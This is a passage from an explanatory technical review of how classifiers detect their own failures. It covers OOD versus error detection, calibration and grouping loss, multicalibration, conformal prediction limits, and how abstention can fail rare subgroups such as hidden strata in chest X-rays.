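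Guérin and colleagues therefore judge a monitor by whether it catches inputs that the model gets wrong, which they call "out-of-model-scope" inputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) includes this approach in a framework for monitoring vision systems that help land aircraft. Guérin and colleagues found that the ranking of six real monitors depended on whether they counted OOD inputs or errors. For example, Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input only if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD inputs.

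They also improved this monitor by ignoring misclassified training images when drawing the boxes. The share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with little effect on false alarms. This probably would not help much with a rare hard group. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Such a network could classify almost all of a group's training images correctly, which would place them inside the boxes, and still often misclassify new members of the group.

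### Training for one task at the expense of the other

Changing how a network is trained can also improve one task and harm the other. In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular methods for calibration and OOD detection help find misclassified in-domain images. Many were useless or harmful, including outlier exposure and several scores based on logits. They found that OOD methods tend to make the network underconfident about images it classifies correctly, so the scores of these images move closer to those of misclassified ones. Calibration methods often reduce overconfidence by matching average confidence to accuracy, which can also make right and wrong predictions harder to separate.

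Their alternative is to look for flat minima, which are settings of a network's weights where small changes hardly affect the training loss. The idea is that a correct prediction with a wide margin should survive small changes to the weights, while a doubtful one may not. Training for flat minima improved failure detection on balanced data, on data where some classes were much rarer than others, and when the appearance of the inputs changed. It also did well on standard OOD benchmarks, so detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs do not always conflict.

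*From Misclassifications to Outliers* compares ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix improved the detection of handwritten digits as OOD inputs but worsened the AURC on in-domain images. A developer would choose a different network depending on which result they looked at.

### How the mix of inputs decides which score wins

The result of a test that combines in-domain and new-class inputs depends on how many of each it contains. Suppose a classifier gets 500 of 10,000 in-domain inputs wrong, and the test also includes inputs from new classes, on which every answer is wrong. The overall AUROC for failure detection is then a weighted average of two AUROCs, one for ranking in-domain errors against correct predictions and one for ranking new-class inputs against the same correct predictions. The weights are the shares of in-domain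 errors and new-class inputs among all failures.

In a hypothetical example, confidence has an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting in-domain errors and 0.80 for detecting new classes, while a density score has 0.55 and 0.95.

| New-class inputs in the test | Confidence | Density score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

The density score does better than confidence only if there are more than about 1,170 new-class inputs. The classifier and the scores are the same in every row. A hospital that rarely sees a new disease should use confidence, even though the density score would do better on a benchmark with equal numbers of in-domain and new-class inputs.

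The performance of Guérin and colleagues' simulated detector depends on the mix in the same way. With a classifier that is 93.7% accurate on in-domain images, a perfect membership test catches 94% of all errors when half the images are from new classes. It catches 64% when new classes make up 10% of the images, and 14% when they make up 1%.

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat in-domain errors when testing for new classes. The usual OOD test counts these errors as familiar inputs that a detector should accept, so it penalizes a score for flagging them. Jaeger and colleagues' convolutional network misclassified about 27% of in-domain CIFAR-100 images, so this choice can matter a lot. Jaeger and colleagues remove such errors from their tests with new classes, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier remove them from all their OOD tests. This is a fair way to isolate the detection of new classes,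 but a score can then rank first even if it misses every in-domain error.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes keeping all the inputs and using two scores, one for whether the input is in-domain and one for whether the prediction is right. The system answers only if both scores pass their separate thresholds. Other methods, such as SIRC, merge two signals into one score. In tests on a standard collection of OOD datasets, adding an OOD score to softmax confidence helped considerably when the OOD inputs were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar.

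One of the proposed measures, DS-F1, balances the share of accepted inputs that are in-domain and correctly classified against the share of all in-domain inputs that are accepted and correctly classified. It uses the pair of thresholds that gives the best result on the test data. Using two thresholds can therefore never give a worse result than using one, because the second can be set so low that it has no effect. In a deployed system, two thresholds can do worse than one, because someone must choose them before seeing the true labels.

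### Vision-language models and robots

*VLM-UQBench* (2026) extends the question to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It tested uncertainty methods on nine of these models, altering the picture, the question or both to make them harder to interpret. Hallucinations, or answers the picture does not support, often accompanied this kind of uncertainty, but changes in the uncertainty scores only weakly tracked them. Some scores that seemed to work well may have relied on answer length. A score can therefore respond to an altered input without helping much to find wrong answers.

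*Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) combines both signals by including a density score in its uncertainty estimate, and it updates its model of the data during use. The method outperformed an earlier one, ViLU, at detecting failures on a dataset of photographs that each contain several objects. It also beat ViLU at detecting three kinds of OOD images, with a 1.3-point gain in AUROC on textures.

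The difference between unfamiliarity and error is clearer in robotics, because a robot can complete a task in an unfamiliar scene. *VLA-Scope* (2026) studied models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Its OOD detector, trained with the help of OOD examples, had an AUROC of 0.945. But the robot failed in 77.5% of runs with a changed camera and only 27.5% of runs with a changed layout, and every type of shift included both successes and failures. The system estimated the risk of failure only for inputs that the OOD detector had flagged, so 216 runs had no risk estimate, and 45 of them failed.

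*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that out-of-distribution scores based on a robot model's internal features varied widely in how well they detected failures across 12 sets of tasks. It suggests that successful runs may also move away from the features seen in training. Its own perturbation-based score detected failures with an average AUROC of 0.866.

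A score can also help detect errors even when it is poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, found that some detectors were close to chance on average at recognizing OOD materials. Yet abstaining on the inputs they scored as most unusual reduced prediction error in most settings. Even the weakest detector beat random abstention in 69% of settings.

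### What averages hide about rare groups

All of these figures are averages over a test set, so a rare group has little influence on them. In the invented X-ray example, rare scans account for 160 of the classifier's 544 errors. Suppose that, instead of giving every scan the same confidence, the classifier has a score with an AUROC of 0.90 for ranking errors on common scans against all correct predictions. For errors on rare scans, the AUROC is only 0.40, because the classifier tends to be more confident in those errors than in its correct predictions. The overall AUROC is then about 0.75, which looks moderately useful. If rare scans accounted for 5% of the errors instead of 29%, the overall AUROC would be 0.875, high enough that hardly anyone would suspect a problem.

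Jaeger and colleagues' nearest test of such groups used sub-classes held out of training, where confidence did much better than distance. But a rare group, unlike those sub-classes, has some examples in the training data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest, but did not test, that when some classes are much rarer than others, scores based on logits and softmax probabilities should deteriorate first, because training distorts the weights for the rare classes. If they are right, the scores that perform best on average could be the least reliable for rare classes. A rare group hidden inside a common class would need a separate test.

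## Can a calibrated model hide high error in a small group?

It can, because calibration compares averages over all the inputs that receive the same confidence. In the X-ray example, the classifier's 95% confidence nearly matches its overall accuracy of 94.56%, which hides its 60% accuracy on the rare scans. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a similar predictor that is miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history. There are too few of these patients to affect the overall calibration error much, but a doctor should not rely on the predictor when treating them.

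We can measure the discrepancy with squared loss. Let y be 1 when the classifier's prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let p be its confidence, which is 0.95 here. The loss (y − p)² is then 0.0025 for a right answer and 0.9025 for a wrong one. If the classifier were right 95% of the time on every kind of scan, its expected loss would be 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Its actual expected loss is 0.0385 on common scans and 0.3625 on rare ones, so the estimate based on its confidence is a little too high for common scans and almost eight times too low for rare ones.

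### Grouping loss

Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give the example of a calibrated classifier that assigns a 60% risk of cancer to a number of people. On average 60% of them have cancer, but that could be because everyone in one half has it and only 20% of the other half do. Grouping loss is the loss that comes from giving the same confidence to cases with different true probabilities. With squared loss, the grouping loss at confidence p is a variance,

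GL(p) = Var[η(X) | confidence = p],

where η(x) is the probability that the prediction on input x is right. Perez-Lebel and his co-authors use a known result that splits a model's expected loss into calibration loss, grouping loss and irreducible loss. The table shows the split for the X-ray classifier, assuming that all scans within a group are equally hard.

| Part of the expected squared loss | Source | Amount |
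|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | The gap between 95% confidence and 94.56% accuracy | 0.00002 |
| Grouping loss | The spread between 96% and 60% accuracy | 0.00498 |
| Irreducible loss | Chance, once the group is known | 0.04646 |
| Total | | 0.05146 |

Lowering every confidence to 94.56% would remove the calibration loss but would not change the grouping loss, which is about 250 times larger.

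Grouping loss is hard to measure because nobody observes η(x). Perez-Lebel et al. take held-out inputs with similar confidence, divide them into regions using the network's features, and compare the accuracy in each region. This gives a lower bound on the grouping loss because it misses differences within each region. They also correct for sampling noise in the measured accuracies. Even if a model were 95% accurate everywhere, its measured accuracy in regions of 30 inputs would have a variance of about 0.0016, a third of the true grouping loss in the X-ray example.

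They tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on artistic and other renditions of familiar objects, even after recalibration. One recalibrated network was strongly overconfident on some of these pictures and underconfident on others. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Similarly, the language model BART had grouping loss on question topics absent from its training, but they found no evidence of any on the topics it had trained on.

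This is fairly good news for in-domain inputs in general, but it is weaker evidence about small groups. Some of their tests split the inputs at each confidence level into two equal halves. If all 400 rare X-rays fell in the same half, the two halves would have accuracies of 93.1% and 96%, and the estimated grouping loss would be about 4% of the true value. Their numerical estimates use more regions, but these regions averaged at least 30 images each, so a group with only a few test images could still go unnoticed.

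### What grouping loss costs

In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) work out how much grouping loss harms decisions. They prove that among all decision rules that use only a model's score, the best one recalibrates the score and then applies the usual threshold. Any remaining shortfall relative to decisions based on the true probabilities comes from grouping loss.

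When the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the recalibrated X-ray classifier still answers every scan, for a total penalty of 544. Someone who knew each scan's group could reduce the total to 424. The difference of 120 comes entirely from grouping.

The cost of a grouping loss depends on more than its size. If abstaining were half as bad as an error, answering every scan would be the best policy anyway, so the same grouping loss would cost nothing. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues therefore derive bounds on the cost from the grouping loss, the average accuracy and the threshold. In the example with a cost of 120, their lower bound is 25, which shows that recalibration is insufficient even when the group responsible has not been identified.

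### Multicalibration

One response is to require calibration within groups as well as overall. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires this for many groups at once. A predictor is α-calibrated on a group if, for each value v it outputs, the average true probability among the group's members with that value is within α of v. It is α-multicalibrated on a family of groups if it is α-calibrated on every group in the family. The X-ray classifier's confidence is within 0.005 of its accuracy overall, but on any family that includes the rare scans, it can be α-multicalibrated only if α is at least 0.35.

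The groups may overlap, and nobody has to list them by hand. The family could contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, or every group that a small decision tree can pick out. But it can't contain every possible group, including ones like the 160 rare scans that the classifier gets wrong, because calibration on all of them would require perfect prediction.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an auditor who looks at the outcomes and then finds a group that did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed something about these people, or they may have been lucky. Fixing the family of groups in advance makes it possible to tell these explanations apart, because the algorithm is then evaluated only on groups it could have identified from the data. This protects a rare, hard group only if the available attributes distinguish its members from everyone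 else.

### Beating the model's own estimate of its loss

Gollakota and colleagues use multicalibration to determine how much a loss predictor can improve on a model's own estimate of its loss. Their baseline is the self-entropy predictor, which calculates the model's expected loss assuming its probabilities are correct. For squared loss, this is H(p) = p(1 − p), which gives the X-ray classifier's estimate of 0.0475.

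The advantage of a loss predictor LP is the amount by which it reduces the average squared error in estimating the loss ℓ,

adv(LP) = E[(ℓ − H(p))²] − E[(ℓ − LP)²].

Suppose a loss predictor can identify the rare X-rays and estimates a loss of 0.0385 for the common scans and 0.3625 for the rare ones. The baseline is off by 0.009 on the common scans and by 0.315 on the rare ones, so the advantage is 0.96 × 0.009² + 0.04 × 0.315², or about 0.004. The average squared error falls from 0.0417 to 0.0376, only about a tenth, because most of the error comes from chance, which no loss predictor can remove.

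Gollakota and colleagues define multicalibration error with weights instead of a list of groups. A weight function c gives each input a number between −1 and 1, and the multicalibration error is

MCE = max |E[c × (y − p)]|,

where the maximum is over all the weight functions in some family. If c is 1 on a group and 0 elsewhere, the expectation is the group's share of the inputs times the average gap between outcome and prediction. For the rare X-rays, its size is 0.04 × 0.35 = 0.014.

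Their main theorem covers any class F of loss predictors. It states that

½ × (largest advantage in F) ≤ MCE ≤ √(largest advantage in F′),

where the weights in the multicalibration error are c = (LP − H(p)) × H′(p), with one for each loss predictor in F. H′ is the slope of H, which is 1 − 2p for squared loss. F′ is a slightly larger class that also includes blends of each loss predictor with the baseline. The theorem holds for squared loss and all other proper losses (proper scoring rules).

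The proof starts from an identity that holds for all such losses,

ℓ − H(p) = (y − p) × H′(p).

The baseline's error in estimating the loss is thus the prediction's own error, y − p, times a factor that depends only on p.

For the left-hand inequality, let δ = LP − H(p) be the correction that the loss predictor makes to the baseline. Expanding the squares gives

adv(LP) = 2E[δ × (ℓ − H(p))] − E[δ²].

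Dropping the last term can only make the right side larger, and by the identity, what remains equals 2E[δ × H′(p) × (y − p)]. This is twice the expectation in the multicalibration error, with δ × H′(p) as the weight. So if a loss predictor has an advantage of 0.004, the multicalibration error is at least 0.002.

For the right-hand inequality, suppose that E[δ × H′(p) × (y − p)] = β for some correction δ between −1 and 1, with β positive. Adding β × δ to the baseline gives a new loss predictor with an advantage of 2β² − β²E[δ²], which is at least β². If an estimate falls outside the range from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearest end cannot reduce this advantage. So a multicalibration error of β guarantees an advantage of at least β², which is why the theorem has a square root. For the X-ray loss predictor, the three quantities in the theorem are about 0.002, 0.004 and 0.064.

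Because the guaranteed advantage is the square of β, it shrinks faster than the best possible advantage as the group gets smaller. Suppose an auditor knows only that the loss is higher on the rare scans, and sets δ to 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then β is 0.04 × 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.0126, and the guaranteed advantage is only 0.00016, although the best possible advantage is 0.004. If the group were a tenth as large, the guarantee would be 100 times smaller and the best advantage about 10 times smaller. A loss predictor that barely beats the baseline on average may therefore reveal a serious fault that affects few people.

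### What an advantage reveals

If a loss predictor with the same information as the model predicts the model's loss better than the model's own estimate (the self-entropy predictor), the model's probabilities are wrong in places the loss predictor can locate. This applies both to separately trained loss predictors such as DEUP and to networks with two outputs, one for the prediction and one for its loss. Gollakota and colleagues conclude that, at the end of training, either the loss output adds little to the self-entropy predictor or the prediction output is not as good as it could be. The loss output might still be useful during training, by showing where the predictions need work.

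Correcting the fault need not change any diagnoses. If the X-ray classifier lowered its confidence to 60% on the rare scans and raised it to 96% on the common ones, a loss predictor given only the group would no longer have an advantage. The classifier would still err on 40% of the rare scans, but its confidence would now match that error rate.

The conclusion is weaker when the loss predictor has information the model lacks, such as notes from a hospital's doctors. The loss predictor's advantage would then show that the notes are useful, but not that the model made poor use of the scans.

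Loss prediction also misses some miscalibration. When the predicted probability is 0.5, the squared loss is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. A classifier with 50% confidence on a group where it is right only 10% of the time would therefore estimate its squared loss perfectly. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several losses that miss different kinds of miscalibration.

Rabanser and Papernot apply the result to 0-or-1 loss and selective prediction. They argue that how far a classifier falls short of the best possible order for abstaining depends on how well it can predict its own mistakes. Gollakota and colleagues also prove that, for a broad class of smooth proper losses, a learner can produce one predictor whose loss estimates are nearly as good as those of the best loss predictor for each loss. Users who weigh errors differently could then each compute an expected loss from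 the same probabilities, without training a separate loss predictor.

### Tests on bank customers

Gollakota and colleagues tested the connection on two public datasets, Credit Default and Bank Marketing. They defined 13 groups of customers in one dataset and 15 in the other, using features such as occupation, education and gender. They trained six kinds of predictor, including logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, and defined each predictor's multicalibration error as its worst calibration error in any group. They then trained four kinds of loss predictor, using the customer's features and the original prediction as inputs.

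The loss predictors had a larger advantage over predictors with higher multicalibration error. For the three kinds of predictor that were poorly calibrated overall, a neural-network loss predictor also had a larger advantage on groups with worse calibration. Its advantage over the three kinds that were well calibrated overall was negligible, even within groups.

The tests support the theorem, but they don't include a case like the rare X-rays, where good overall calibration hides a large error in a small group. They do show that calibrated predictors don't always have this fault. The loss predictors may also have missed smaller groups, since the tests examined only groups defined in advance.

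### How many labelled cases are enough?

Checking a known group takes labelled members of that group. The usual formula for estimating a proportion with 95% confidence shows that measuring a 60% accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 369

labelled cases. If the group makes up 4% of scans and nobody can select its members in advance, a hospital would need diagnoses for some 9,200 random scans. For a group that makes up 0.4%, it would need about 92,000.

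Detecting a serious problem takes far fewer cases. The 40 or so rare scans in a random 1,000 would be enough if the hospital knew to check them, since they would contain about 16 errors, compared with about 2 expected at 95% accuracy.

Searching for an unknown group is harder, because some groups will have low measured accuracy by chance. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 groups of 40 scans each, and the classifier's true accuracy is 95% on all of them. About 14 groups would still contain six or more errors, which is a measured accuracy of 85% or less. A group with an accuracy of 60% would stand out from these, but one with a true accuracy of 85% would not.

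The theory of multicalibration has to allow for both problems. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guarantee calibration only for groups whose share of the population is at least some minimum, γ. The number of samples in their bound is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5).

Adding groups to the family raises the bound only slightly, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. But reducing the minimum share from 4% to 1% multiplies the bound by 8, and halving the permitted error α multiplies it by about 45.

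*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) reports tighter results for a version of the error averaged over the whole population. For a finite family of groups, about 1/ε³ samples are necessary and sufficient to learn a predictor with error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The X-ray classifier has an error of about 0.024 by this measure, so ruling out its fault requires a smaller ε, which makes 1/ε³ about 76,000. A similar fault in a group a tenth as large would contribute about a tenth as much to the error, which multiplies the figure by about 1,000. These are worst-case figures, and a developer who suspects a particular group can manage with far less data.

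Okoroafor also considers a regulator who wants to check a predictor that someone else trained. For some families of groups, computing the multicalibration error of a given predictor is harder than learning a new multicalibrated one. The difficulty arises when a predictor outputs many different values, because a group's errors at each value add to the total. Multicalibration error would be easy to compute for a classifier that gives every input the same confidence.

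### Conformal prediction and its limits

Conformal prediction attaches a range of values to a prediction, with a guarantee on how often the range contains the true value. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version that works with any model. A developer fits the model on part of the data and records the size of its errors on the rest. To get 95% coverage with 99 held-out cases, the developer takes the 95th smallest error and extends every new prediction by that amount in both directions. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when ranked with the 99 held-out errors. The range therefore contains the true value with a probability of at least 95%.

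This guarantee makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it holds only on average over cases. Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who gives each patient an interval for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The intervals could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. If 4% of patients were under 25, 99% coverage among the rest would be enough to reach 95% overall.

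A patient would prefer conditional coverage, where the interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value for people with exactly that patient's features. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution. When features vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every point. Without an assumption of smoothness, outcomes at one point could be completely different from those at all nearby points, and a finite dataset could never rule this out. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar results for estimates of a conditional mean. The expected error on an input is also a conditional mean, so a guarantee for each individual input would need some assumption about which inputs are alike.

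Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement, 95% interval coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use intervals that miss at most 0.05 × δ of all cases. Even if every miss falls in one group of that size, the intervals miss at most 5% of the group. For groups of 4%, this requires 99.8% coverage overall. If errors are normally distributed, every interval would be about 58% wider than an ordinary 95% interval. The paper's main new result is that, when features vary continuously, no method with this guarantee can do essentially better than the crude one.

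The result assumes that the guarantee must hold for every sufficiently large group, however oddly defined. A hospital can do better if it names a limited family of groups in advance. Barber and colleagues' method computes a margin of error for each group and gives each patient the widest margin among their groups. This works well if the family is simple relative to the number of cases in the smallest group. If the family is flexible enough to separate the available cases in every possible way, the method is no better than the crude one. The remedy is much like the one in multicalibration, and it also gives no specific guarantee for a hard group that nobody thought to describe.

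A search that ranks groups by the model's own uncertainty could miss a small group on which the model is confidently wrong. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this kind of search in *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining* to find groups with unusually wide prediction intervals or unusually long lists of possible classes. They also note that methods designed to keep these lists short tend to miss the true class too often in hard groups.

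### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, examined this problem using data from two studies of ageing and Alzheimer's disease, with 400 and 658 participants. They trained two kinds of model to forecast brain and cognitive measurements up to four years ahead from a patient's first visit, and added conformal intervals. For each attribute with an expected direction of risk, they chose the highest-risk group before looking at its results. These groups included people with severe symptoms, people with a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, and people aged 80 or over.

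The intervals met their coverage target on average, but in the groups at high clinical risk, coverage fell short by a mean of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). In the smaller study, for example, one model's intervals had a target of 90% but covered 82.5% of visits by patients with the most severe dementia ratings. The mean shortfall was 0.0 points in the demographic groups, which were defined by sex, age, education and race.

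The zero for demographic groups is also an average. Interval coverage was about 5 points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for people with little education, but better results in other groups offset these shortfalls. The group-level figures are uncertain, since the 82.5% comes from only 40 visits. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how many groups had a shortfall (57 of 68 combinations in one place, 44% of high-risk groups in another), so the mean shortfalls are probably a better guide.

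Zhong and colleagues identify two causes. One is that some groups have more large errors than the population as a whole, so an interval based on everyone's errors is too narrow for them. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help. The smaller the group, the further its coverage can fall below the target. If the intervals cover 95% of all cases, coverage can be at most 5 points lower in a group that makes up half the population, and at most 20 points lower in one that makes up a fifth. If a group makes up 5% or less, the intervals could miss every one of its members and still cover 95% of cases overall.

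The other cause appears when a developer tries to fix this by computing a separate interval for each group. An interval based on the largest error among n held-out cases from a group covers only n/(n + 1) of new cases from that group on average, so a 95% target needs at least 19 held-out cases. With fewer, the standard rule is to make the interval infinitely wide, but Zhong and colleagues used the largest observed error because an infinite interval is no help to a doctor. In the smaller study, one model's population-wide intervals covered 95.6% of visits by people with two copies of the risk variant, but separate intervals for that group covered only 57.8%.

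Both problems can affect the same patients. Among people in the smaller study who had both the risk variant and severe dementia ratings, population-wide intervals with a 90% target covered only 64% of visits. This group had about 12 held-out visits from which to compute a separate interval.

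## Do classifiers abstain on the rare groups they get wrong?

Abstaining below a confidence threshold can protect a rare, hard group from wrong answers if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong about that group than when it is right. On several standard datasets, classifiers do not meet this condition. They may abstain more often on such groups than on others and still give many confident wrong answers. On one dataset, the classifier's accuracy on the examples it answers from the group falls as it abstains more. The main cause is that classifiers rely on a cue that predicts the label for most of the training data but fails for the rare group.

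### Hidden subgroups in medical images

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro et al., 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognized subsets of cases within a class. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, so researchers can't tell from a test set with only the broad label whether a classifier misses one of them.

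Their most worrying case is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which can be fatal if untreated. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain. On a large public set of chest X-rays, a network detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.87, but a radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then labelled the test cases for drains and found an AUROC of 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, the overall AUROC mostly reflected the network's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

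Rarity alone doesn't make a group hard. In a set of limb X-rays, abnormal cases with metal hardware made up 11% of the images but were the easiest to detect, while degenerative joint disease, at 43%, was much harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest four causes of poor performance on a subgroup: few examples, inaccurate labels, subtle visual signs and misleading cues such as the drain. Searching patients' recorded attributes will miss any group defined by something that wasn't recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that alarms based on feature distance can miss subtle differences in how images were taken, even when these make a classifier less accurate.

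### How a cue produces confident errors

A made-up classifier for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) shows why a misleading cue is so harmful to abstention. Doctors often drain the fluid with a chest tube. Suppose 90% of training patients with a tube have fluid, and 90% of those without a tube do not. The presence of a tube then adds log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to the log-odds of fluid, and its absence subtracts the same amount. Visible signs of fluid also add to the log-odds. All three patients in the table have fluid.

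| Patient | Evidence from tube | Evidence from visible fluid | Total | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, faint signs | +2.2 | +0.5 | +2.7 | Fluid (right) | 94% |
| No tube, faint signs | −2.2 | +0.5 | −1.7 | No fluid (wrong) | 85% |
| No tube, clear signs | −2.2 | +3.0 | +0.8 | Fluid (right) | 69% |

With a threshold of 80%, the classifier answers for the second patient and abstains on the third. When a patient has fluid but no tube, the classifier is right only if the visible signs of fluid outweigh the missing tube, often by a small margin. Its right answers for these patients therefore tend to have low confidence, and a stricter threshold removes them first.

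The classifier may still be calibrated. If the tube and the visible signs are independent pieces of evidence, 85% of all patients with no tube and equally faint signs have no fluid. The other 15% get a confident wrong answer. A better reader might find stronger signs of fluid in the same pictures, but this classifier has not learned to detect them.

### Memorizing the exceptions

The training data include some of these exceptions with correct labels, but training on them may not fix the problem, because a large network can fit them one by one without learning what they have in common.

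In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) defines a measure of how much a learning algorithm memorizes the label of a training example. The measure is the probability that the model labels the example correctly when trained on it, minus the probability that it does so when trained without it. If these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.10, the memorization is 0.85.

Feldman argues that accurate learning often needs such memorization. Natural data contain many rare subpopulations, and a dataset of n examples will include some of them only once. A subpopulation that appears once might have a true frequency of about 1/n, in which case more examples of it are reasonably likely to appear, or it might be far rarer. The learner cannot tell which from a single example, so it does best to fit them all. Feldman gives an illustration with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations whose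 frequencies are inversely proportional to their rank. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their subpopulation, and an algorithm that fits them poorly has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

This benefit depends on what Feldman calls coupling, the assumption that the prediction for one member of a subpopulation tends to carry over to the others. The assumption fails if the network recognizes an exception by details found only in that one picture.

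Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found what looks like this failure. They trained networks of different sizes to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most of the blond people are women. The training gave extra weight to small groups such as blond men. The smallest network had an error rate of 12.4% on its worst group in training and 25.6% in testing. The largest networks made no training errors at all, but had an error rate above 60% on the worst group in testing. (Without the extra weight, error on the worst group was high for networks of every size.)

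Sagawa and colleagues' explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorizing fewer examples. In one of their simulations, the cue agrees with the label in 90% of the 3,000 training examples, so a model that follows it has 300 exceptions left to memorize. The features that determine the label are so noisy that even the best rule based on them alone would get about 476 examples (16%) wrong. Following the cue therefore leaves less to memorize, although it is useless for the exceptions. Large models had a worst-group test error of about 55% in this simulation, compared with 28.5% for the best small model. When the researchers replaced the cue with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did best.

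*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports a more extreme form of the same pattern. When the misleading cues were strong, networks often labelled every minority example in the training set correctly but almost none in the worst test group.

### Abstention on five datasets

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested how abstention affects such groups. They used five datasets with known misleading cues and grouped the examples in each by their combination of label and cue. They trained networks to minimize average loss, without group information, and tracked the group that had the lowest accuracy before any abstention.

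| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy of the worst group as the classifier abstains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is the person's hair blond? | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Is this a waterbird or a landbird? | Water or land in the background | Rises at times, falls at others |
| CheXpert-device | Does the X-ray show pleural effusion? | A support device such as a chest tube | Rises at times, falls at others |
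| CivilComments | Is the online comment toxic? | Mention of a Christian identity | Rises at times, falls at others |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Negation words | Rises slowly |

The smallest group in CelebA's training set is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 faces. In Waterbirds it is waterbirds on land, with 56 of 4,795 pictures. In CheXpert-device it is X-rays that show effusion without a support device, which make up 4.9% of the training set.

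Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, so abstention would seem to work to someone who checked only the average. On MultiNLI it did help every group, but unequally. When the classifier answered only half of all inputs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The error rate therefore fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the next worst. Jones and colleagues got similar or slightly worse results when they repeated the tests with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the prediction varies.

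In the earlier invented example, the classifier gets 240 of the 400 rare X-rays right and 160 wrong. Suppose its confidence now varies from scan to scan, and a threshold keeps the 200 most confident predictions, of which 80 are right and 120 are wrong. Accuracy falls from 60% on the whole group to 40% on the kept scans. Deferring the other 200 scans still prevents 40 errors, which is worthwhile if a referral is a tenth as bad as an error, but deferring 200 of the 400 at random would prevent about 80.

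Jones and colleagues compare each classifier with two references that keep the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but distribute them differently across groups. The group-agnostic reference picks them at random from all the right and wrong answers. The "Robin Hood" reference picks them to make the groups' accuracies as equal as possible. Suppose the threshold also keeps 7,800 right and 84 wrong answers on the common scans, which raises overall accuracy from 94.6% to 97.5%. The rare scans would then fare as follows.

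| | Right answers on rare scans | Wrong answers on rare scans | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| The classifier's own confidence | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Group-agnostic reference | 200 | 60 | 77% |
| Robin Hood reference | 240 | 6 | 98% |

Both references require the true labels, so nobody could use them in practice. They show how much of the benefit of abstention reaches the worst group. On the real datasets, the classifiers did substantially worse on that group than even the group-agnostic reference.

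### The margin distribution

To explain these results, Jones and colleagues define a prediction's margin as its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. They measure confidence on a scale that starts at zero, which for two classes is half the log-odds of the chosen answer. With a threshold of τ, the classifier answers correctly when the margin is at least τ, answers wrongly when it is −τ or lower, and abstains in between. If F(m) is the share of margins at or below m, the accuracy on answered inputs is

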